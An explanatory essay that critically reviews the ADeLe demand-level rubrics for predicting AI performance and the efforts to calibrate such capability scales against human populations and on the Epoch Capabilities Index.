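A difference of one level can matter a great deal. The human raters put one olympiad problem at level 3 for volume (ten to 100 minutes), while GPT-4o put it at level 4 (100 to 1,000 minutes). Larger disagreements were less common, but in one, the human raters thought that a question about the results of fertilisation required no knowledge of applied sciences, and GPT-4o gave it a 4.

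Zhou and colleagues also tried other models as raters. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o (0.83), while a much smaller Llama model agreed less (0.74). They also shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The order of the options shouldn't change what a question demands, but the agreement between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92 instead of 1.

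Random errors like these largely average out over thousands of items, but a consistent bias does not. If GPT-4o always rated chemistry demands half a level too high, every system's chemistry score would also be half a level too high. We could still compare two systems' chemistry scores, but we couldn't compare one system's chemistry score with its logic score.

### Benchmarks that miss their target

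Zhou and colleagues used the item ratings to check whether each benchmark tests what it is supposed to test. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its items have an average level of at least 2 on that dimension and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it includes both easier and harder items. It is specific if its average level is below 2 on every dimension it isn't supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

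| Benchmark | What its designers wanted to measure | Where its items have high and varied demands |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about events in time | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic and abstraction, but also attention and identifying relevant information |

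These verdicts depend on some debatable choices. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-offs and decided which of their dimensions each benchmark claimed to measure. A benchmark with every item at level 4 in logic would fail the sensitivity criterion because its levels don't vary, yet it could be excellent for comparing systems with abilities close to 4. Still, the mismatches in the table are too large for the cut-offs alone to explain, and they are a good reason not to assume a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

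### The same model can and can't reason

Demand levels can also help to settle arguments in which both sides have benchmark scores to cite. One of the 15 models, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, got these results on four tests that people use to measure reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.5% | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 |
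| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly at levels 3 and 4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | Reasoning around level 3, knowledge at the top levels |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4 |

The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, so we would expect it to do well on GSM8K and have trouble with olympiad problems, as it did. Without those ability scores, someone could cite the GSM8K result to show that the model can reason, or the olympiad result to show that it can't.

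Zhou and colleagues also found that GPQA Diamond, the harder part of GPQA, requires slightly less reasoning than the full set, and that its extra difficulty comes mainly from specialist knowledge. A high score on it is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than many people assume. They found that in the Apple study's puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, larger puzzles got higher ratings mainly for volume, while the demands on reasoning stayed in the middle of the scale. This supports the view that the models failed because small mistakes accumulated over long solutions.

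The profiles explain the order of the four scores better than their size. A model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning should solve more than half of the level-4 items, but this one solved only 13% of OlymMATH Hard. Those problems are demanding in several ways, and the combination seems to make them harder. For example, if a problem made four independent demands and the model had a 60% chance of meeting each one, it would have a 13% chance of solving the problem.

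Explanations that come after the results are also easy to produce. A better test is to predict results in advance.

### How to mark a prediction

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. It estimated the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, they trained two kinds of predictor on the text of the questions instead. One used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the outcome.

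They scored the predictions in two ways. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the predictor gave 90%, 80% and 40% to three items that a system solved, and 60% and 30% to two that it failed. The success has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing at random gives 0.5 on average.

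The second measure, expected calibration error, compares predicted success rates with actual ones. If a predictor gives each of 100 items an 80% chance of being solved and the system solves 70, the predicted rate is off by ten percentage points. If it gives each of another 300 items a 30% chance and the system solves 90, the predicted rate is exactly right. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of items, which here is 0.025.

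A predictor needs to do well on both calibration and AUROC. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so a predictor that gave every item a 71% chance of success would have no calibration error. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because it couldn't distinguish the items GPT-4o would solve from the ones it would fail.

### Familiar items, new tasks and new benchmarks

On new items from familiar tasks, the demand-based predictors had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. The fine-tuned Llama predictor had about the same AUROC but a larger calibration error, 0.04. It also took around 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, whereas a demand-based predictor took about four seconds to train on a laptop once GPT-4o had rated the items.

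Zhou and colleagues then withheld whole tasks from the training data. The demand-based predictors scored 0.81, the fine-tuned Llama 0.79 and the word vectors 0.74. When they withheld whole benchmarks, the demand-based predictors fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the text-based ones fell much further. This is the result one would hope for, because a text-based predictor can pick up patterns of wording that are associated with success on one benchmark but irrelevant to the next.

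These are good results, but they don't show that all 18 rubrics are necessary. Zhou and colleagues also trained predictors on much less information.

| Information about each item | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
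| One rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row uses a single rating from GPT-4o of how difficult each question is. On new items, the full set of ratings predicts performance much better than this single number. On new benchmarks, which matter most to anyone planning to use a system for something new, the difference is only 0.05, and the single rating covers about four-fifths of the distance from chance to the full result. However, a single number can't explain why a system failed, which is a large part of the rubrics' purpose.

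Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks partly to a lack of variety in the training data, where many combinations of demands are missing because there are only 63 tasks. They expect better coverage to bring the scores back up. But the test may also have been easier than it looks, because the 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and six of the benchmarks, all about time, came from one paper. Withholding one of those six could leave similar ones in the training data. Predicting results on benchmarks that appeared after the rubrics would be harder.

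The AUROC also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1, the strongest model in the study. The collection has few items hard enough for a model like o1, so o1's failures may often have come from faulty questions, slips or bad luck. This collection would probably be even less useful for predicting the performance of the much stronger models of late 2026.

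GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, but this may partly reflect its other roles in the study, since it also rated the items and helped to mark the answers. Its role as rater doesn't seem to be the reason, because it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 or the small Llama model rated the items. However, Zhou and colleagues also removed about 12% of the items because GPT-4o and a Claude model marked GPT-4o's own answers differently, and removing these hard-to-mark items might have made GPT-4o more predictable.

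Most of this evidence comes from the team that designed ADeLe, which has published the results for every item so others can recheck the analysis. A good predictor could be used to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it, or to hold back a question that no available model can handle. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the ADeLe co-authors, suggests that the method could also cover propensities (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), which would make it more useful for safety testing.

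### Predicting from the ability scores alone

Each predictor in the table learned directly from a model's successes and failures which combinations of demands led to failure, without using the ability scores. The predictors' accuracy is therefore evidence that the demand levels contain useful information, but not that an ability profile is a good summary of a system.

Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles with a simple formula that requires no training. For each dimension, it subtracts the item's demand level from the system's ability and uses a logistic curve to convert the difference into a probability of success. It then averages the 18 probabilities and a number for how easy the answer is to guess, giving extra weight to low values.

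The best version of this formula had a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.76 on ADeLe's items. That AUROC is well below the trained predictors' 0.84 on new items and barely above the 0.74 they reached with only atypicality, volume and unguessability.

Part of the trouble is that averaging hides a fatal weakness. Suppose a system has only a 1% chance of meeting one of an item's demands and a 90% chance of meeting each of the other 18. The system will almost certainly fail, but the formula gives it a 78% chance of success. A better formula might predict performance more accurately from the same abilities. For now, a profile is useful for quickly seeing a system's strengths and weaknesses, and a trained predictor is better for deciding whether to trust it with a particular question.

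### Twenty-one models over time

By 2026, ability profiles existed for 21 models, enough to look for trends. If we group the 18 dimensions into ten and plot the best score so far against release date, nearly every group rises in a straight line, with attention the main exception. None of the lines levels off, and none shows a sudden change of speed like the one Epoch AI found in its index in 2024.

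The trend for volume is the easiest to interpret. Each level represents tasks that take ten times as long as those at the level below, so steady progress in levels means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can handle. METR found the same pattern using tasks that people had been timed doing.

A straight line means much less for the other dimensions. In logic, for example, it shows steady progress only if the step from level 3 to level 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and nobody has established that. Only a few models set a new record in each group, so a change in the rate of progress would be hard to spot. The 21 models include no version of Claude, and they had no access to tools such as web search or a calculator during the test.

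By now the trend lines have passed level 5 in all ten groups. On the volume scale, an ability of 5 would mean a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a competent person nearly 17 hours. But no one timed people on these items, and the items provide very little information about performance at that level.

### Where people come back in

Zhou and colleagues describe their demand and ability levels as "completely independent of other tasks and AI systems". This is largely right for other AI systems, since testing a new model doesn't change any existing score. The mix of items also seems to matter little. When they removed most items with near-identical demands, leaving 6,179, the models' ability profiles looked much the same.

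The scales do refer to people. The knowledge scales use stages of schooling, and the volume scale uses a competent person's time. Levels are formally defined by how common it is for people to be able to solve an item. At least 95% of random samples of 1,000 people should contain someone who can solve a given level-3 item, which means that about one person in 330 can solve it. For level 4, the samples have 10,000 people. Zhou and colleagues didn't test anyone to check whether their items fit this definition. They call their spacing of the levels a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to later work.

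A scale can refer to people and still be fixed, as the foot is, if everyone interprets the reference the same way. School stages are an imperfect reference because countries teach the same topic at different ages. The example items in the rubrics help define the levels more precisely.

The levels also depend on which model rates the items. GPT-4o is a commercial model from 2024, and later evaluators will want to use a better one. If the new model is stricter, it will give new items different levels from old items that are just as demanding. Evaluators could detect this by having both models rate the same few thousand items.

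### A brilliant logician who knows no law

Each ability score comes from items on which no other dimension has a higher demand level. This works well for a system whose abilities are all about equal, but it can badly underrate one with uneven abilities.

Suppose a system has an ability of 6 in logic but only 1 in knowledge of social sciences, which includes law. With a slope of 1, it should solve 88% of the level-4 logic items that require no law. Suppose also that half of the level-4 logic items require law at level 3. The system has a 12% chance of knowing enough law for one of these items, so its chance of solving it is about 11%. Its success rate on all the level-4 logic items drops to 49%, and judged by that level alone, its logic ability would appear to be about 4 instead of 6. These failures would not count against its knowledge of law, because the filter leaves out items that demand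 more logic than law.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes the scores depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. They defend the filter on practical grounds, because items requiring only one ability are rare. They want future versions to include more items with few demands, which would reduce the problem.

### Above level 5

The collection has few items around the levels where results for today's systems become informative. After filtering, only 48 items remain at level 5 for volume, 19 for attention and one for verbal expression. A strong system's score can therefore depend more on the assumption that every system fails at level 20 than on the system's own results.

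Suppose a system solves 90%, 89%, 88%, 87% and 86% of the items at levels 1 to 5. If that trend continued, its success rate would reach 50% at around level 24. With an assumed failure at level 20 that carries half the weight, the best-fitting curve gives an ability of about 9. Moving the assumed failure to level 12 lowers the ability to about 7.

Zhou and colleagues consider zero success at level 20 plausible given what the levels mean. This seems right, since a level-20 task on the volume scale would take a person about two trillion years. But zero success is also plausible at many lower levels, and the score depends on which level is chosen. Two strong systems tested on the same items would probably still be ranked correctly, but the distance between their scores, or between either score and level 5, would mean very little.

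The remedy for items that have become too easy is to write harder ones and to describe levels 6, 7 and beyond. Zhou and colleagues say the scales need this, and that the new levels must leave the old ones unchanged. The March 2025 preprint described the scales as ones "that do not saturate". That is true of the numbers, which have no upper limit, but a particular set of items can still become too easy.

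### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Zhou and colleagues defend their claim to a ratio scale by arguing that AI testing needs a true zero more than human testing does. No person has zero ability, but a task can require none, and a developer can give a system as little computing power as they like. Zhou and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly treat ordinal ratings as an interval scale when there are at least five levels.

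The volume scale shows what is wrong with the claim, because its levels are not a ratio scale even though time in minutes is. The levels follow the logarithm of time, so an item at level 4 takes about 100 times as long as one at level 2, not twice as long. The zero is also arbitrary. Level 1 covers tasks of one second to one minute. If the scale had started at one minute, levels 2 and 4 would have become levels 1 and 3, and the harder item would be rated three times as demanding as the easier one, although neither item had changed.

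For the other dimensions, "no demand" is at least a natural place to put zero, but nobody has tested it. ADeLe has no items rated zero on every dimension. Zhou and colleagues found that the weakest models' fitted curves start well below 100% even at level 0, which they attribute to those models' difficulty in following instructions. They also acknowledge that psychometricians have long disputed whether a scale from an item response model has meaningful units.

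There is much better evidence that the levels are in the right order. On 17 of the 18 dimensions, success fell as the level rose, counting only items that demanded at least as much on that dimension as on any other. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the collection has few suitable items.

Anyone could use the published results to test whether the steps between levels are equal. If they are, and the logistic curve is right, a model's log-odds of success should fall by the same amount at each step from level 2 to level 5. If one step were too large for every model, the designers could correct the spacing, but if each model had a different pattern, no spacing would suit them all.

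## How can human performance be placed on an intrinsic scale?

On ADeLe's scales, about one person in 330 should be able to solve a level-3 item, but Zhou and colleagues did not test anyone to check. Romero and colleagues try to supply the missing human data. They want each level to stand for a known share of the world's population, so that solving a level-4 logic item would be as rare as solving a level-4 chemistry item. An AI system's ability would still come from its own answers, and human results would determine only how far apart the levels are.

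### One person in how many?

In the simplest version of the calibrated scale, an item is at level *L* if one person in *B* to the power *L* can solve it:

level = −log_B(share of the world's population that can solve the item)

The base, *B*, is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. The original scales assumed a base of 10 for every dimension. The choice of base matters most at the highest levels, as the table shows for three bases and a world population of 8.2 billion.

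| Base | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | People alive who could solve a level-5 item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 3,450 | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 34 million | 240 |

Level 5 could therefore describe the population of a large city or the passengers on one aeroplane.

The paper also uses a second formula, with an extra square root:

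share who succeed = √B × B^(−L)

With a base of 10, this gives 32% at level 1 and 3.2% at level 2. It puts level 1 in the middle of the band from 10% to 100% instead of at the bottom. But the formula gives 316% at level 0 and stays above 100% for every level below 0.5. Zhou and colleagues' own rule avoids this. It says that 95% of random samples should include someone who can solve the item. At level 0 a sample is a single person, so 95% of people should succeed. The square root moves every item by the same half a level, so it doesn't affect the distance between levels or the estimated bases.

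### Five tests and a question about walking

To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues needed questions with known human success rates. They took text-only questions from five sources, and a language model rated each one using ADeLe's rubrics.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300, from 30 countries |
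| ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests | Mostly students, about three-quarters of the original sample in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 adults, from a study that recruited people aged 40 to 69 | 13, with two minutes for all of them |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of Britain and the United States | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population. Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of, but PISA includes no adults to weight. Romero and colleagues therefore used language models to make the adjustment.

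One PISA question, for example, gives a formula that links the length of a man's paces to the number he takes per minute, and asks how fast a man with 80-centimetre paces is walking; 19% of the PISA sample answered correctly. The prompt describes the sample, gives the question and the 19%, and asks for the chance that a randomly chosen person alive in 2025 would get it right, with instructions to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline. Five models of different sizes and from different developers answered 27 wordings of such prompts.

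"Everyone alive" includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human level easier for AI to reach than it would be if healthy, educated adults set the standard. They also point out that very populous countries, such as India and China, can dominate the result.

### Is the adjustment better than none?

Nobody knows the true success rates for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave the models one subgroup's success rate on a question, such as the rate for women or for a single country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample.

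The paper emphasises the models' low errors on ICAR. But a subgroup's rate is often close to the full sample's, so the adjustment is useful only if it gives a lower error than the unadjusted subgroup rate. The paper reports both errors for two of the tests.

| Test | Average error, no adjustment | Average error, five models | Correlation, no adjustment | Correlation, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
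| ICAR | 6.8 points | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, every model reduced the error, and the best, GPT-5 Chat, more than halved it. On TIMSS, two models had slightly smaller errors than no adjustment and three had larger ones. The raw subgroup rates also matched the pattern of easy and hard questions better than any of the five models did. The comparison is rough, because the unadjusted figures are averages over groups, while the models' figures pool thousands of predictions. Still, there is little sign that the adjustment helped on TIMSS, which is closer to the real problem. Going from one country to many, as on TIMSS, is more like going from a sample to the world than going from women to everyone in ICAR's sample of mostly American students.

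The results also varied by country. In one cluster, which included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02. Romero and colleagues argue that the unreliability is systematic, since the method works better for cultures that are well represented in the models' training data. That may be true, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so a world estimate would depend most on the countries where the method is weakest.

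The models disagreed widely when they estimated success rates for the whole world. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the test-takers' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. A large difference could be correct, because the world may do much worse than schoolchildren who have just studied the material, but the models can't all be right. If 60% of pupils solve a question, a world estimate 9 points lower puts the question at level 0.3 on a base-10 scale, and an estimate 44 points lower puts it at level 0.8.

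### Do language models know what people find hard?

Educational researchers have tested a related skill, judging how difficult a question is, because a model that could do this would save them from trying the question out on hundreds of students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models questions from medical licensing, English reading and American college admission tests, together with the correct answers. They compared the models' difficulty estimates with real students' results using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. For the medical questions, the average over all models was only 0.13.

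The stronger models tended to overestimate the students, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Averaging several models' estimates therefore removes little of this shared error. Asking a model to imagine weak, average and strong students and then averaging its answers helped somewhat, raising GPT-5 to 0.47.

Romero and colleagues set an easier task, because their prompts include a real success rate as a starting point. They expect that larger and better-trained models may fix the poor results on TIMSS, but Li and colleagues found that model scale did not reliably help. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty best and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy. All the language models had trouble recognising the hard questions,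 which fix the upper levels of a scale.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more promising method. Models answered test questions as whole classrooms of American pupils of varying ability, and the researchers fitted an item response model to the simulated answers. The results correlated with real pupils' success rates at up to 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth grade and 0.82 for twelfth grade. Models weaker at mathematics simulated pupils better. Calibrating a scale for the whole world this way would also require convincing simulations of people in countries such as Egypt and Indonesia, and nobody has shown that models can produce them.

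### Bases from 1 to 32

With their world estimates in hand, Romero and colleagues checked how quickly success falls as the demand level rises. They chose the items for each dimension with the same filter as Zhou and colleagues. They turned each estimated success rate into a difficulty using base-10 logarithms, averaged the difficulties at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The slope gives the base:

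B = 10^slope

The slope for volume is 1.5, so each level is 10^1.5 (about 32) times as rare as the one below. The base uses only the slope, but the last column of the table also uses the fitted line's starting height.

| Dimension | Base | Level 5, from the base alone | Level 5, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 700,000 |
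| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,450 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 35 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 90 |

If these figures are even roughly right, a profile with a 5 on every dimension is very uneven by human standards. One level of volume corresponds to about two levels of knowledge, so a system would need a knowledge level above 10 to be as exceptional as one at level 5 for volume. This makes it hard to see how Romero and colleagues can conclude that AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in its other abilities.

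They recommend moving some volume and attention items up the scale, and adding harder items for comprehension and spatial reasoning. They consider the knowledge and metacognition scales well calibrated. That is generous, because with a base of 5.1, level 5 is about 29 times as common as it would be with the intended base of 10.

The individual bases are too uncertain to use for conversions. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for mind modelling (working out what others think) slopes so that people appear to do better on more demanding items. The line for spatial reasoning starts so high that only about 3% of people would solve a level-1 item, which can't be right for items that are easy in every respect. A base close to 1 may also mean that the rubric's levels don't match what people find hard.

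The rarest levels lie far beyond the human data. Every sample had fewer than half a million people, which is too small to measure a success rate of one in 34 million. Level 5 for volume means nearly 17 hours of work, while most questions in school and reasoning tests take a few minutes. The broad finding that one base doesn't suit every dimension is still plausible, because Zhou and colleagues had spaced the levels by a rule of thumb.

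### Does this bring the population back?

Romero and colleagues define the levels of their scale by shares of humanity, which makes it look population-relative, but they deny that their method is circular. They argue that we could take the average foot of the world's population as a unit of length, then use it to measure both people's feet and other objects.

This answers part of the objection well. Once evaluators have fixed the bases, they can add any number of AI systems without changing existing scores. They can also place particular groups of people on the scale. For example, Romero and colleagues suggest that PISA students may be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

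But feet determine only the size of the unit of length. Two feet are twice as long as one because we can lay two rulers end to end, and this would be true whatever people's feet were like. On the calibrated scale, human results also determine the spacing of the levels. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve and we express it in IQ-style points. With a base of 10, levels 1 to 5 fall at 119, 135, 146, 156 and 164 points, so the first step is 16 points and the last is 8. Equal steps in rarity are therefore unequal steps on the scale psychologists normally use, and there is no human-independent quantity we could use to determine which scale is right.

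The human reference also has an upper limit. One person in 8.2 billion corresponds to level 9.9 with a base of 10, and to level 6.6 with the base of 32 used for volume. Above that limit, evaluators would have to rely on the written rubrics or on extending the line.

Human abilities also change. By common estimates, about 12% of adults could read in 1820, and about 87% can today. An item that required only simple reading would have been at level 0.9 then and would be at 0.06 now. Evaluators could move the item and change every score that depends on it. Or they could keep the item at its old level and accept that the level no longer matches the share of people who can pass it, which is how the foot survived as a unit of length.

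### A virtual eighth-grader

Two other approaches mark where particular groups of people fall on the scale without changing the scale itself. If the human data turn out to be wrong, only the marks need correcting.

The first uses part of the same TIMSS data. The analysts who drew the trend lines for 21 models on ADeLe's scales wanted to add human reference lines, but considered the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile. Instead, they took 183 questions that pupils aged 13 to 14 had answered in many countries, and built virtual pupils from the international success rates. One virtual pupil solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved, and fails the rest. If four questions had success rates of 65%, 40%, 25% and 15%, this pupil would solve the first three. A virtual median pupil would solve only the first.

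If stronger pupils solved every question that weaker ones did, a question with a 20% success rate would separate the top fifth from everyone else. On that reasoning, the analysts could calculate the virtual pupil's abilities from its right and wrong answers, much as they would for an AI system. They had enough data for seven of their ten groups of dimensions, and on all seven the best language models overtook the pupil at the edge of the top fifth between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

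Real pupils are less consistent than the virtual pupil, who is equally strong in everything. Someone in the top fifth overall will miss some easy questions and may be much better at algebra than at biology. The line is therefore probably somewhat higher than most real pupils at that rank would reach on every dimension. It also represents only 13- and 14-year-olds who took a school test, not adults. But it is based on observed success rates rather than guesses about how untested people would have done.

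### Human groups on the Epoch index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to make values on the Epoch Capabilities Index easier to interpret by entering groups of people into the fit as if they were AI models. The lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks, sorted them into groups and estimated a capability for each group. The scores below are on the index's underlying scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.81.

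| Group | Capability | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (crowd workers and other non-specialists) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (highly educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD-level specialists and professionals) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, when GPT-5 was the best model in the data |
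| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The dates come from a straight line fitted to the scores of the three best models at each point in time. The forecast already looks too late for mathematics, because GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

The groups have very few members. The domain experts' position depends on two results from GPQA Diamond (70% and 81%) and one estimate from the paper that introduced MMLU, another benchmark. The top performers are a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player of GeoBench, a test of working out where pictures were taken. A later version of the analysis counts the same medallist as a domain expert. The claim that "AI passed domain experts in May 2025" is therefore mostly about multiple-choice science questions.

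The lab also had to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks, including the first ARC test, because people find them easy and AI systems have found them hard. With those benchmarks included, average humans ranked above experts. The index rates a benchmark as harder when AI systems do worse on it, so crowd workers got a lot of credit for solving common-sense puzzles. The skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests, and they scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. When the lab filled some gaps by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

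This dependence on the tested population is more serious than the one in Romero and colleagues' scale. The order of the human groups depended on which tasks were difficult for AI systems. The human marks can also move whenever someone refits the index. The ADeLe Team criticises this instability in a post promoting its own method.

A reader on LessWrong objected that AI can't have passed the average human, since average humans still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its labels describe results on closed-ended technical tests, where the models beat the people who took them, not the ability to replace workers.

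A later version of the analysis, from the end of August 2026, replaces the single scale with four. By then, the best models had probably surpassed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with skilled generalists on long practical computer tasks, and probably better than the average person but worse than experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody had given to recent models.

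Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so even in this version the analysts had to require experts to be at least as good as average people at everything. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six, and in those four, the best models were below the average person on abstract puzzles. None of the runs included GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the comparison on puzzles is already out of date.
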